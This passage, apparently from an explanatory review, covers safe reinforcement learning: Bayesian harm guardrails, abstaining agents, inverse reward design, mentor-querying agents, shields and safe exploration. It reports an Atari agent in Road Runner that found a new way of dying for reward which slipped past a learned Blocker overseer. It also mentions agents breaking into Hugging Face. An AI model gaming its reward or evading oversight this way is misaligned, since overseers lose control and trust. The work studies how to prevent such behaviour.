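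This result requires independent observations from a source that does not change. The list of models must be finite or countable, the true model must be on it with a prior above zero, and no two models may predict exactly the same data. The two world models for valve B fail the last requirement, because they predict the same data until somebody opens the valve.

A second theorem does not require independence, so it suits an agent whose choices affect what it observes. It also allows models that predict the same data. It relies on the fact that, under Bayes' rule, evidence seldom counts strongly against the true model. For any small probability δ, the chance that the true model's posterior ever falls below δ times its prior is at most δ. If δ is 5% and the true model's prior is 1%, its posterior has at least a 95% chance of never falling below 0.05%.

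The guardrail therefore uses a cut-off α smaller than δ times the true model's prior. It keeps every model whose posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of that model and all the more probable ones. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true risk never exceeds the highest risk predicted by any model it keeps, for every action at every step, even when data is scarce.

For valve C, the guardrail would keep model 2 if α were no more than about 0.09, which would limit the risk to 2%. If α were 0.01 or less, it would also keep model 3, and the limit would be 90%. To protect against harm when the true model has a prior of 1%, with δ at 5%, α has to be below 0.0005, so model 3 stays. If model 3 had started at 50% and the evidence had lowered it to 1%, α could be nearly 0.025, and the guardrail could drop it. So the method can discard a danger that the evidence has made unlikely, but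 it keeps one that was only unlikely to begin with. In practice, nobody knows which model is true, so the designers have to decide how low the true model's prior could be and still be covered.

Bengio and colleagues also give a simpler version of the bound for dependent data, which divides the largest product by δ times the true model's prior. For valve C, that is 0.009 / 0.0005, or 18. Every probability is at most 1, so this bound gives the guardrail no information.

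The guardrail also has to distinguish harm from the record of harm. One world model may describe whether harm has occurred, and another whether somebody has recorded it. While the records are accurate, no evidence distinguishes the two models. With a small enough α, the guardrail very probably keeps both models until the recording first fails. If the model of actual harm counts tampering with the records as harmful, the guardrail can try to block the first attempt to tamper with them.

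### A game with exploding machines

Bengio and colleagues tested these guardrails on a simulated gambling machine with ten levers. The agent knew each lever's ten yes-or-no features but not the pattern that determined which features paid. It could therefore learn about one lever by pulling another. If a single payout exceeded a certain amount, the machine exploded and the game ended, so the levers that paid best were also the most dangerous. A game lasted up to 25 steps, and the researchers ran 10,000 games for each guardrail.

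When α was close to 1, the guardrail based on the second theorem rejected few actions, and explosions were frequent. When α was close to 0, it rejected almost everything, so there were few explosions and little reward. The guardrail based on the largest product was about as cautious, although it assumes independent data and the game's data were not independent. At middling values of α, the second theorem's guardrail gave results similar to those of a guardrail that averaged the models' predictions. Sometimes it earned less reward and allowed more explosions than the averaging guardrail, and sometimes it earned more and allowed fewer.

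The test did not show that pessimism beats averaging, but the conditions favoured averaging. The researchers drew each hidden pattern from the same prior that the agent started with, so the average was based on the best possible prior. A pessimistic guardrail would probably help more if the prior gave the real danger too little weight, but the experiment did not test this.

The researchers included a guardrail that knew the game's hidden pattern, but the machine still exploded often when the guardrail permitted actions with up to a 10% chance of an explosion. An agent that took a 10% risk at each of 25 steps would have a 93% chance of causing an explosion. The limit on each action therefore has to be far stricter than the risk people would accept over the agent's whole life.

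### Declining to act

Some agents have neither a mentor nor a set of world models. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut give such an agent an existing policy that works well in familiar situations. At each step, the agent either follows that policy (commits) or abstains and earns zero. Committing earns at most 1 unit but can lose any amount. Abstaining teaches the agent nothing, so it can learn about a situation only by committing there or in a similar one.

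Liaw and Plaut represent each situation as a point, with the most familiar one at the centre, and measure a situation's unfamiliarity by its distance from the centre. They assume that the reward for committing is positive at the centre and changes by at most *L* per unit of distance. This resembles the assumption about similarity that Plaut and colleagues make for agents with mentors.

An agent that commits without checking the distance can have infinite expected regret after one step. Suppose that committing at a distance *d* earns 1 − *d*, and that the first situation is at distance 2 with probability 1/2, distance 4 with probability 1/4, distance 8 with probability 1/8, and so on. Each of the infinitely many possible distances adds 1 to the average, so the average distance and the expected loss are both infinite. Abstaining for the first hundred steps and then committing blindly would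 only postpone the infinite expected loss. Committing with a small fixed probability would still leave the expected loss infinite, because multiplying an infinite loss by any positive probability gives an infinite result.

The algorithm defines a trusted region around the centre and always abstains outside it. It divides the region into small cells. In each cell, the agent commits and keeps a running average of the rewards. If that average is so far below zero that neither chance nor variation within the cell can explain it, the agent permanently stops committing there. The agent is pessimistic outside the region, but inside it assumes that committing is acceptable in each cell until the rewards show otherwise.

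The region is small enough that the agent can make up for a mistake inside it during the rest of the run. Its radius is the natural logarithm of the number of steps, *T*, or about 13.8 for a million steps. If *L* is 1, a mistake there sets the agent back by roughly 14 units at most. In one dimension, each cell would be 0.01 wide, so the region would contain about 2,800 cells.

Liaw and Plaut prove that the agent's regret per step shrinks towards zero if the situations are independent draws from a fixed distribution. The proof guarantees little for shorter runs. In one dimension, the main term of the regret bound over *T* steps grows like *T*^(2/3) × (ln *T*)², which is about 1.9 million for a million steps, ignoring constants. An agent that never committed would lose at most 1 million over the same run.

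The simulations were more encouraging. Liaw and Plaut tried two distributions of situations, one in which very unfamiliar situations were rare and one in which they were fairly common, and two kinds of policy, one that worked everywhere and one that got worse as situations became less familiar. Over runs of up to 500,000 steps, their algorithm did well in all four combinations. A standard learning algorithm did well in three but very badly when unfamiliar situations were common and the policy failed in them. The tests were simple and one-dimensional, and Liaw and Plaut present them as illustrations rather than a rigorous trial.

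In some runs, the agent can never safely commit. Suppose every situation in a run of *T* steps lies at a distance of *T*, where a single commitment might lose about as much as the agent could earn in the whole run. No algorithm can then guarantee low regret, by the argument about two worlds with the same history. The agent can stay safe only by abstaining at every step, even though committing might have earned 1 unit each time.

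The algorithm also needs to know the length of the run, the amount of random noise in the rewards, and *L*. It does not cover traps like Hell, where the loss is too great however long the run is.

### Terrain the designer never considered

An agent may predict correctly what an action will do and still not know how bad the result is. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli et al., 2017) describes an engineer, Alice, who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She designs its reward function, the rule that scores each outcome, for places without lava, and does not think to penalise lava. When the robot meets lava, the route that scores best may go straight through it.

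The researchers have the robot treat Alice's reward function as evidence of what she wants, not as a complete definition. They assume that a designer is more likely to choose a reward function if it produces behaviour she values in the places she designed it for. In symbols,

P(designed reward | true reward) ∝ exp(*k* × true value of the resulting behaviour in training),

where *k* expresses how good the robot thinks Alice is at designing rewards. Her choice is evidence that she prefers dirt to grass, because a different preference would have shown up in training. It is no evidence about lava. A true reward that heavily penalises lava would have produced the same behaviour in training as one that ignores it.

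The robot needs caution as well as uncertainty to stay out of the lava. Suppose it considers three scores for crossing equally likely, −10, 0 and +10, and a detour scores −4. The average score for crossing is 0, so a robot that chose the route with the best average would drive through. A robot that chose the route with the best worst case would compare −10 with −4 and take the detour. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) lists several ways to build in this caution. The robot can consider the worst case for each location or for the whole route, avoid places where the possible scores vary widely, or compare each place with a familiar reference.

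Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested their method in a small grid world called Lavaland and report that a robot using it did substantially better than one that followed the designed reward literally. In the harder versions, the designer had not built a lava detector, so the robot worked from raw sensor readings, and it still avoided the lava. In another test, two sensors that had always given matching readings in training gave conflicting readings for some squares. The robot went to a target that both sensors detected.

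The method works only if the sensor readings differ from those in training. If lava produced the same readings as dirt, the robot would have no reason to avoid it. The method would also make the robot avoid new surfaces that are safe, such as a wooden bridge, because the robot would have no evidence about how Alice would score those either.

### What has to be true

A pessimistic agent is safe only if some model in its set includes the danger, or at least predicts a loss in the right place. If no model does, the agent in effect gives the danger a prior of zero, and no amount of caution towards the other models will help. An unsigned essay, *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, raises this objection to the guardrail. It argues that confirming that the set contains an adequate model of the world would require much of the checking that the guarantee was supposed to make unnecessary, and that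 the guarantee has no fallback if the true model is missing.

Bengio and colleagues note that their result about independent data can be adapted to cases where the set doesn't contain the true model. The posterior then settles on the models closest to the truth, as measured by how well they predict the data. But a model could predict a thousand openings of valve A almost perfectly and be completely wrong about valve B, so the adapted result offers little protection against unobserved harm.

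Cohen and Hutter's answer is to make the set of world models enormous. If it includes every model that a computer could simulate, assuming that it includes the true one is hardly a restriction. But no computer could do the calculations for such a set, and Cohen and Hutter acknowledge that their agent is practical only when the set is very simple. Designers who shrink the set to make the calculations feasible have less reason to trust that it includes the true model.

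The other methods have computational problems too. An exact version of inverse reward design would have to consider every reward function Alice might have written and solve a planning problem for each one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead use a sample of reward functions, or treat Alice's function as a set of demonstrations. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) points out that the robot still needs a prior over true rewards and a feasible way to approximate the posterior. Liaw and Plaut's algorithm runs on a laptop in one dimension, but with ten dimensions and a million steps it would have more than 10^16 cells and could visit only a tiny fraction of them.

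Bengio, in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, is more optimistic about computation. He hopes to train neural networks to estimate the posteriors and argues that the estimates can approach the correct values as computing power grows. More powerful computers would then make the guardrail safer, whereas in most accounts of AI catastrophe they increase the danger. He lists unsolved problems, including how to search quickly for a cautious model, how to express harm in a form a program can use, and how to keep the agent from learning to find actions whose risk the network underestimates.

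More computing power would not supply information about harm. Bengio and colleagues assume that some process will generate data about what counts as harmful, and leave the design of that process to future work. Information about a harm that nobody has observed would have to come from something other than a record of accidents.

All of these agents also need something safe to do when they refuse an action. Liaw and Plaut assume that abstaining always earns zero, and Cohen and Hutter's agent relies on a mentor. In the gambling game, rejecting every lever ended the game. Leaving valve B shut may be equally harmless, but an agent that controlled the cooling of a chemical reaction could cause an explosion by doing nothing.

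### Would such an agent do anything useful?

Critics can reasonably object that an agent that imagines enough dangers would never act. Cohen and Hutter's set of models includes one in which reward ends after B is first opened, and others in which it ends after a new pump is first used or after the first Sunday shift. They acknowledge that extreme pessimism did more harm than good in Gaskett's 2003 experiments. The guardrail had the same weakness at the lowest values of α, where it rejected almost every lever.

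Cohen and Hutter reply that their agent eventually earns at least as much as its mentor, and can earn more. In one example, a mentor flips a fair coin to choose between heads and tails, although heads always earns 1 unit and tails only half a unit. The agent learns to choose heads more than half the time, whatever the value of β. It improves on the mentor here without trying anything new, since the mentor has already shown that both choices are safe.

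For harder tasks, Cohen and Hutter argue informally that a 99% pessimistic agent should act on any pattern it can establish with more than 99% confidence. People often fail to notice or use patterns that well supported, so the agent could still outperform them. This is plausible for ordinary inefficiencies in a plant, such as a pump that runs when nobody needs it. But protection against an unnamed danger may require a β far above 99%, as in the example that needed 99.9999%, and fewer patterns would meet that standard. Cohen and Hutter also have no result showing how long the agent would take to match its mentor.

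Liaw and Plaut's agent is less vulnerable to the objection because it abstains only in unfamiliar situations. If those make up 1% of what it meets, it loses at most 1 unit in every 100 steps by abstaining. If nearly everything is unfamiliar, the agent is nearly useless, but its designers would at least see this from how often it abstained.

Bengio and colleagues list excessive caution first among their open problems. However much data the agent has, some simple models that fit it may still treat harmless actions as harmful, and nobody has shown how to limit how much the agent loses by avoiding those actions. They suggest letting a mentor demonstrate harmless behaviour, as Cohen and Hutter do. The agent could then do anything the mentor had shown to be safe. But if the engineer never opened valve B, the agent would probably never open it either, even in a plant where opening it was harmless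 and could have earned 10,000 units.

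## Can the agent ask someone who knows?

The pessimistic agent turns to its mentor when its own plans look bad enough. Plaut and colleagues study an agent that can learn only from its mentor. At each step it observes a situation and either picks an action itself or asks the mentor, who then shows what she would do. It never receives a score. Each action has a payoff, which is the probability of getting through that step without a catastrophe, given that none has happened so far. But nobody can observe this probability, only whether a catastrophe happened.

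### Chances that multiply

An agent's chance of getting through a whole run without catastrophe is the product of its payoffs at each step, so a payoff of 0.999 at every step leaves only a 37% chance over 1,000 steps. Plaut and colleagues therefore define regret as the mentor's chance of getting through the run minus the agent's. If the mentor would have a 99% chance and the agent has a 95% chance, the regret is 0.04.

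Their goal is for both this total and the fraction of steps on which the agent asks to approach zero as runs get longer. A longer run can carry less total risk because the agent knows the run's length in advance and is more careful from the first step when the run is longer.

The agent never observes payoffs, so they can't affect what it does. A guarantee for this agent therefore covers many harms at once, including harms nobody has thought of, as long as advice for one situation carries over to similar ones. The agent doesn't need to know whether the engineer keeps valve B shut to prevent a rupture, a fire or a leak.

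### Why a few questions are not enough

A mentor alone does not solve the problem. Plaut and colleagues prove that if an algorithm asks the mentor on a shrinking fraction of steps, its worst-case regret approaches 1 as runs get longer. In the worst case, then, the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe even though the mentor is perfectly safe, and even if the agent knows in advance every situation it will meet. The only alternative is to keep asking at a constant rate for ever.

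The plant can illustrate the proof. Suppose only the pressure varies, on a scale from 0 to 1 divided into 10,000 bands. In each band, one of two valves is perfectly safe to open. The other carries a small risk, which rises from zero at the edges of the band to its highest in the middle. There is no pattern to which valve is safe, so advice about one band doesn't help with the next.

If *L*, which limits how fast risk can change with distance, is 1, the wrong valve carries a risk of at most 1 in 20,000, and 1 in 40,000 on average. An agent that asks 1,000 times in a million steps gets advice about at most a tenth of the bands. It has to guess in the others, and it guesses wrong on about 450,000 steps. Its chance of finishing the run without harm is about 1 in 77,000.

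If the number of questions grows more slowly than the number of steps, there is always some number of bands that defeats the agent, but it can't be too large or too small. With a million bands, the limit on how fast risk can change would make each mistake so mild that an agent that erred at every step would still have about a 78% chance of getting through. With only a few hundred bands, 1,000 well-placed questions would cover them all.

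### When asking works

The bands are hard because the mentor's behaviour has no pattern to learn. Plaut and colleagues get a guarantee by assuming that the agent knows a simple enough set of policies that includes the mentor's.

One measure of simplicity is the VC dimension. When there are two possible actions, it is the largest number of situations for which the set has a policy to match each combination of answers. Take the policies of the form "open the valve if the pressure is below some limit". For any single pressure, one of these policies opens the valve and another keeps it shut. For two pressures, no policy opens the valve at the higher one and keeps it shut at the lower one, so the VC dimension is 1. With the 10,000 bands, every combination of answers is possible, so the VC dimension is 10,000, and it grows as the proof uses more bands for longer runs.

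A finite VC dimension is enough if the situations are not too concentrated in any small region. Without that condition, an opponent could keep choosing pressures between the highest one known to be safe and the lowest one known to be dangerous, and the agent could keep making mistakes. If a stricter measure, the Littlestone dimension, is finite, the guarantee holds for any sequence of situations. For the simple rule about a pressure limit, the Littlestone dimension is infinite.

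If either condition holds, along with the similarity assumption, the agent's regret and its rate of asking both shrink to zero. The algorithm combines Hedge, a standard learning method, with a check for unfamiliar situations. Hedge gives each candidate policy a weight and usually picks one at random in proportion to the weights. Occasionally, at random times, it asks the mentor and lowers the weight of every policy that disagrees with her. Before following the chosen policy, the agent finds the nearest situation in which the mentor has demonstrated the action that the policy recommends. If that situation is too far away, the agent asks her.

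A calculation shows why both parts are necessary. Under the similarity assumption, reusing advice from another situation adds at most *L* times the distance between the two situations to the risk. If *L* is 0.02 and the distance is 0.5, the limit is 1%, which may be acceptable for one step. Over 1,000 steps, the limits add up to 1,000%, which guarantees nothing. To keep the added risk to 1% over the whole run, the distance would have to shrink to 0.0005.

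Hedge makes this less demanding, because an action that matches what the mentor would have done adds no risk, however far away the advice came from. If the agent departed from her choices on only 20 of the 1,000 steps, a distance of 0.025 would be short enough. Hedge limits how many mistakes the agent makes, and the distance check limits the harm from each one. The permitted distance still has to shrink as runs get longer, because even rare mistakes add up.

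### Earning a reward as well

An agent that shut every valve might keep the tank intact but produce nothing. Plaut and colleagues' later paper on irreversible dynamics also requires the agent to earn nearly as much reward as its mentor, in an environment that is never reset.

The agent can do worse than its mentor by acting worse than she would in its current situation, or by having reached a worse situation than she would have. Long-term damage is of the second kind. The earlier guarantee covers every harm that fits the similarity assumption, so the researchers can apply it to a "harm" they define themselves, roughly that of drifting away from the situations the mentor would have reached. An agent that reliably avoids this drift cannot fall far behind her.

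If each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, the agent's total reward over *T* steps falls short of the mentor's by at most *T* + 1 times the agent's regret for catastrophe, measured here as the sum of the extra risks. If that regret were 0.01 over 1,000 steps, the agent would earn at most about 10 units less than the mentor. The proof also assumes that reusing advice in a similar situation leads to similar results, not only to a similar chance of safety.

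Plaut and colleagues think this may be the first formal proof that an agent can earn high reward and come to rely on itself in an unknown, unlimited environment where mistakes can be permanent. They do not consider the algorithm ready for use. Computing its large list of candidate policies takes a lot of computation, and it assumes that the agent can observe everything relevant about its situation. The proof also guarantees only that the agent will perform nearly as well as the mentor. If she runs the plant safely at half its capacity, an agent that did the same would satisfy the guarantee.

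### A mentor who is safe but unskilled

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) shows how an agent can do better than its adviser. The agent can let the adviser act at any step and observe both the action and the result. The adviser must never take an action that destroys value in the long run, and must have at least some small fixed probability of taking the best action in every situation. An engineer who picked at random among the safe settings would qualify.

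The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing both the environment and the adviser's habits. As in Thompson sampling, it draws one at random and follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a while. The adviser never does anything unsafe, so the agent takes each action only if every hypothesis still on its list implies that she might take it in that situation. Otherwise, it hands over to her. The agent drops hypotheses whose probability falls too low.

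Suppose the engineer uses a pump's best setting only one time in 20. Plaut and colleagues guarantee that their agent will do about as well as she does, while Kosoy's agent eventually does almost as well as if it always used the best setting. Kosoy's agent also needs the adviser less and less often. If it plans over 10,000 times as many steps, the bound on the number of requests is only 10 times as high.

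Kosoy's result holds even if the adviser is unskilled, but a single trap among the adviser's habits would invalidate it. It also requires a finite number of hypotheses, situations and actions, and the true hypothesis must be on the list from the start. The bound on regret grows with the number of hypotheses raised to the power 1.5, which is a factor of 1,000 for a list of 100. Ignoring the other factors, the bound would give no useful guarantee until the agent planned over more than a trillion steps. Plaut and colleagues point out that if there are finitely many situations, a patient agent could eventually ask about every one. Their own agent has to work where no situation ever repeats exactly.

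### Blocking instead of asking

Both of these agents decide when they need help. In the 2017 Atari experiments by Saunders and colleagues, a person made that decision, watching every frame for four and a half hours and blocking dangerous actions. A neural network called the Blocker then learned to imitate the person's decisions and took over permanently.

The agents learned to play Pong and Space Invaders well without a single catastrophe. In Pong, a catastrophe was moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen, and in Space Invaders it was shooting the player's own barriers. In Road Runner, where it was losing a life on the first level, catastrophes still happened, but their rate fell by a factor of 50, from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame.

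The Blocker at first failed in Road Runner, where an agent can gain points by dying at the right moment, because it then repeats an easy level. An early version of the Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent found another. It ran along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for its pursuer, a position that probably looked unlike anything in the Blocker's training data. The death rate rose almost to what it was without oversight. The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the 20,000 labelled frames and retrained the Blocker, which cut the average death rate by a factor of 20.

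Saunders and colleagues also estimated how much of a person's time such oversight takes. They multiplied the time per observation by the number of observations for each attempted catastrophe and by the number of attempts the Blocker needs as examples. For Pong this was 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or about four and a half hours. But a trained agent attempted a catastrophe only about once in 100,000 observations, so collecting 120 examples from it would take about 110 days of continuous watching. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms to explore, they estimated at least a year.

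*Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (2022) later described an agent that builds a list of catastrophic actions and never repeats one. In Pong, agents that were penalised for catastrophes but not blocked kept causing them because they forgot what they had learned. A stored list would prevent that forgetting. But the agent has to make each mistake once before it can list it, and it must be able to tell which action was to blame. The method also assumes that the list is short enough to store. It could suit mistakes that a designer can tolerate once, which excludes the tank.

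Saunders and colleagues suggested that the human overseer could take a break while the agent stayed in familiar territory, if an algorithm could call the person back without ever missing a new danger. The distance check that Plaut and colleagues propose does this, and their theorems give conditions under which it is enough. Developers have also begun to use software instead of a person as the overseer, as in the automated monitoring that OpenAI introduced after its agents broke into Hugging Face. This saves labour, but the software may also miss some dangers, as the Blocker did.

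### Watching how careful people are

An agent can also learn from people without asking them anything. In inverse reinforcement learning, the agent observes someone's behaviour and infers what rewards they seem to be pursuing. This method has difficulty with catastrophes because many different rewards would produce the same behaviour. If a person walks around a cliff, the agent can infer that falling would be worse than the detour, but not whether the fall would be a nuisance or fatal.

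Hanslope and Aitchison (2023), in *Imitating careful experts to avoid catastrophic events*, add another clue, the person's level of care. They use a four-by-six grid with a cliff along one edge and a goal at the end of the cliff. The player picks a direction and a level of care, *c*. The move goes as intended with probability 1 − 2^(−*c*), and otherwise the player moves in a random direction. Each extra level of care halves the chance of a random move and subtracts a fixed number of points from the score.

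The level a player chooses therefore shows how bad a fall would be. Suppose, to simplify the experiment, that every slip ends in a fall and each level of care deducts 1 point. Going from level 9 to level 10 lowers the chance of a fall by 1 in 1,024, which is worth 1 point only if a fall loses the player at least 1,024 points. Going on to level 11 would lower it by a further 1 in 2,048. A player who stops at level 10 must think a fall would lose them between 1,024 and 2,048 points, and the observer can infer this without anyone falling.

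In the experiment, a program that knew the best policy played 100 games with 14 levels of care available, and the learner correctly inferred how severe a fall was. One of the researchers then played ten games, holding a key down for longer to be more careful. The rewards inferred from these games varied considerably but still reflected that severity. A standard method, given 10,000 games but no information about care, located the cliff and the goal but greatly underestimated the penalty for falling.

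The two methods weren't compared under quite the same conditions, because the standard method worked in a version of the grid where moves never went wrong. The human player also knew the game thoroughly and entered the level of care directly. Outside a game, the learner would have to infer care from something like slowness, and people are slow for other reasons too. Still, this method conveys the size of the harm, which a demonstration alone leaves out.

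### Monkeys, snakes and flowers

Hanslope and Aitchison took the idea partly from animals, which can learn to fear a predator by watching a frightened parent. Susan Mineka, Michael Cook and their colleagues studied this in laboratory-raised rhesus monkeys. *Generalization of socially transmitted and instructed avoidance* describes one experiment in which monkeys with no fear of snakes watched their parents with real, toy and model snakes. Five of the six observers came to fear and avoid snakes, including in new surroundings.

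Cook and Mineka (1989), in *Observational Conditioning of Fear to Fear-Relevant Versus Fear-Irrelevant Stimuli in Rhesus Monkeys*, tested whether monkeys would learn to fear any object by watching other monkeys react to it with fear. In two experiments, they edited videotapes of frightened monkeys so that the monkeys appeared to be reacting to a toy snake, a toy crocodile, flowers or a toy rabbit. Each group of observers watched one kind of tape over 12 sessions. The observers learned to fear the snakes and the crocodile, but not the flowers or the rabbit.

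The editing let the researchers control what the fear seemed to be about, so the difference probably lay in the observers and not in the performances. *Fears, Phobias, and Preparedness* (Öhman and Mineka, 2001) offers one explanation, which is that primates evolved a system for learning fear that responds most readily to things that threatened their ancestors. On this account, a monkey that learns about snakes without being bitten combines its parent's reaction with a kind of prior that the deaths of earlier animals helped to form.

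Such a prior would be little help with valve B, which resembles nothing that threatened a primate's ancestors. An artificial agent need not share this limitation, and some other animals learn fairly easily from each other to avoid arbitrary things. But an agent with no prior at all would have to work out which of the many objects in view the mentor was reacting to, and if it guessed wrong, it might learn to avoid something harmless, such as the flowers.

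### When the mentor has never seen the harm

A mentor can keep an agent away from a danger she doesn't understand. If the engineer leaves valve B shut only out of habit, an agent that copies her is as safe as one whose mentor knows about the tank. This is an advantage of comparing the agent with her actions rather than her knowledge.

Asking becomes a problem when the situation is also new to the mentor. In the theorems, the mentor has an answer for every situation. A real mentor, such as an engineer, would have to guess, and the agent is only guaranteed to do about as well as her guesses. If those guesses carried a 1 in 1,000 risk of harm at each step, she would have a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 steps safely, and so would an agent with no regret at all. Plaut and colleagues think that high-stakes uses need a mentor who is almost always safe, and that where none exists it may be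 better to avoid the application.

Ignorant advice can also do lasting damage. The theorems assume that the mentor's policy never changes. If she said B was safe at a certain pressure and later found out about the tank, the algorithm would still keep the old demonstration and treat nearby pressures as familiar. Random questions might eventually lower the weight of the policies that open B, but the distance check would not make the agent ask her again.

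*How observing others influences the subsequent acquisition of fear of bodily sensations* reports a similar effect in monkeys, which acquired less fear, or none, from watching a frightened companion with a snake if they had first watched a calm one. This effect is useful if the snake is harmless. But if the calm companion had never met a dangerous snake, its calm would make the observers less able to learn from a companion that had.

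Care is also an unreliable signal when the person does not know about the harm. A player who did not know about the cliff would move quickly along its edge, and Hanslope and Aitchison's learner would conclude that falling was only slightly bad, because the method infers how bad the person believes the harm to be. Similarly, the overseers in the Atari experiments could block catastrophes because they had defined them and had chosen ones that a person could recognise and prevent at the last moment. An engineer who watches valve B but does not know about the tank three rooms away would have no reason to intervene.

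### Advice without a reason

The mentor in the theorems shows what she would do but does not explain why. Suppose she keeps B shut at a pressure of 8 bar. She may do so because the tank is weak, or because a colleague is working on the pipe that afternoon. A weak tank is a reason to keep B shut at high pressure on any day, while the colleague's work is a reason to keep it shut at any pressure, but only that day. The agent sees the same action either way, so it relies on the distance measure to tell which situations are similar.

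A reason can also save the agent many questions. If it asks whenever the pressure is more than 0.025 bar from the nearest pressure it has advice for, covering the range from 0 to 10 bar may take a few hundred demonstrations. The engineer could have explained in one sentence that B leads to a tank built for 5 bar, but none of the algorithms here can use such a sentence.

The Blocker had the same weakness. Its labels recorded which actions the overseers had stopped, but not that the danger was touching the pursuer. It had to learn this from images, and it failed in an unfamiliar corner of the screen. Saunders and colleagues suggest adding explanations of what caused each catastrophe, which would take more of the overseer's time per label but might produce a more reliable Blocker from fewer examples.

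In 1993, Mineka and Cook reported a comparable effect in monkeys. All the observers showed distress in the first session of watching a frightened monkey, but only those that could also see the snake it was reacting to continued to show fear in later sessions. In a further experiment, observers acquired a significant fear of snakes after a single session. An observer seems to learn quickly from another's fear when it can see the cause, and very little otherwise.

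### The price of an answer

The theorems guarantee that the rate of asking falls towards zero, but it may fall very slowly. In the later paper by Plaut and colleagues, the main term in the limit on questions over *T* steps is *T* raised to the power (2*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 2), where *n* is the number of measurements that describe a situation. Ignoring constants, the limit for a million steps is about 32,000 questions with one measurement and about 534,000, or more than half of all steps, with ten. With ten measurements, the limit would not fall to 1% of steps until the run had lasted 10^44 steps.

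At one minute per answer, 32,000 questions would take the engineer 22 days without a break, and 534,000 would take just over a year. These are upper limits, and an agent that keeps meeting similar situations would ask far less. Plaut and colleagues expect that an initial set of recorded examples would help considerably, because the agent would not have to get all its examples by asking. But records cover what people have already done, so the remaining questions would tend to be about unusual situations, which probably take the engineer longest to answer.

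The models also assume that the environment doesn't change before she answers. Saunders and colleagues slowed their games down so that a person could keep up, and they note that a person needs at least about a tenth of a second to process an observation. A person therefore can't oversee tasks that are too fast and can't be slowed down. Some mistakes must also be caught before the danger is visible. In ordinary Pong, a player may lose a point because of an error made hundreds of frames earlier. If the temperature in a chemical reactor were rising and the engineer needed a minute to reply, the agent would have to act safely on its own until she did.

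## What can designers build in before the agent acts?

An agent that has no time to ask for help must rely on what its designers knew before it started. They might know a rule it has to obey, a set of safe situations, or a policy that avoids harm. Each of these can prevent an accident that the agent would otherwise have to learn from.

### Enforcing a rule

Suppose the plant's engineer knows that the tank behind valve B can hold 5 bar. She writes the rule "the tank never exceeds 5 bar", and a separate program blocks any action that would break it. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues call such a program a shield in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017). They write the rule in temporal logic, a formal language for describing events over time, and generate the shield from it automatically. The shield can either give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from or correct only the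 agent's choices that would break the rule.

When a shield forbids an action, it sets that action's probability to zero and scales up the others until they add up to 100%. If the agent would have opened valve A with 50% probability, waited with 30% and opened valve B with 20%, blocking B raises the first two to 62.5% and 37.5%. If the shield forbids every action, a default policy takes over.

The shield has to look ahead as well as check the present moment. Suppose the tank gains 1 bar per second until B is fully shut, and B takes two seconds to shut. At 4.9 bar the pressure is still within the limit, but nothing can keep it there, so the shield has to start closing B at 3 bar. *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes how the automatic method looks ahead. The method separates what the system controls from what the environment controls, and looks for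 a way of acting that keeps the rule whatever the environment does. If it finds one, the agent and the shield together never break the rule.

This works even if the agent has never experienced a rupture and is a bad learner. But the shield guarantees only that the agent follows the rule. If corrosion has weakened the tank so that it bursts at 4 bar, the shield will allow a rupture even though the rule is never broken. The guarantee also depends on the engineer correctly describing how the plant responds. If the tank actually gains 2 bar per second, a shield that starts closing B at 3 bar will let the pressure reach 7 bar.

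If nobody can write the rule, a list of past catastrophes can serve as the shield. *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* tested such a list in a grid where some squares occasionally turned to lava. The agents saw only a code for the lava's arrangement, so they could not apply what they learned about one square to the next. In the single-agent test, the agent with the list was the only one to learn the best route. Every other algorithm repeated at least one mistake within 200 attempts. A risk-averse algorithm made fewer mistakes overall because it hardly moved.

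Ten agents that shared one shield learned faster and made fewer mistakes as a group than ten with separate shields. For a company with 1,000 identical plants, sharing a shield could mean losing one tank instead of 1,000, but it would not prevent the first loss. A shared shield would not help with a harm so large that the first instance affected everyone.

### Moving outwards from safe ground

A designer who doesn't know where danger begins may still know a safe place to start. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) describes an agent that starts in a region known to be safe and explores from there. The agent can measure, with some error, how safe its present situation is, and it must keep that measurement above a threshold. The designer also builds in the assumption that similar situations are similarly safe.

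Suppose the engineer knows that valve B is safe at 10% open. A gauge shows how far the tank is below its pressure limit, and the agent must keep this margin at 1 bar or more. The engineer also knows from the valve's design that opening it by one more percentage point reduces the margin by at most 0.1 bar.

At 10%, the gauge reads 3 bar. Allowing for error, the agent takes the margin to be at least 2.8. It then accepts another setting *s* as safe if

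2.8 − 0.1 × (the distance from 10% to *s*) ≥ 1.

Every setting up to 28% passes. The agent then checks which of these settings it can reach. If the valve moves by at most 10 points at a time, the agent can open it to at most 20% on this step. The agent also checks that it could return to its old settings without passing through an unsafe one. If the valve jammed whenever it was more than 15% open, settings above 15% would fail this check, even if the pressure there were harmless.

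If the valve doesn't jam, the agent considers the settings where a good reading would allow it to accept new ones, and picks the one it is least certain about. This is usually at the edge, so it moves to 20% and takes a reading. If the margin there is at least 2.4 bar, every setting up to 34% passes the test, and the agent repeats the process. It learns that 34% passes without having tried it, and it never has to let the margin run out.

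Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the agent never enters an unsafe situation and eventually explores everything it can safely reach, up to a chosen accuracy. It does not explore safe regions that it could reach only by crossing dangerous ones. The agent also has to know in advance exactly where each action leads, what the safety threshold is and how quickly safety can change. Turchetta and colleagues say the task would be impossible without some knowledge of this kind.

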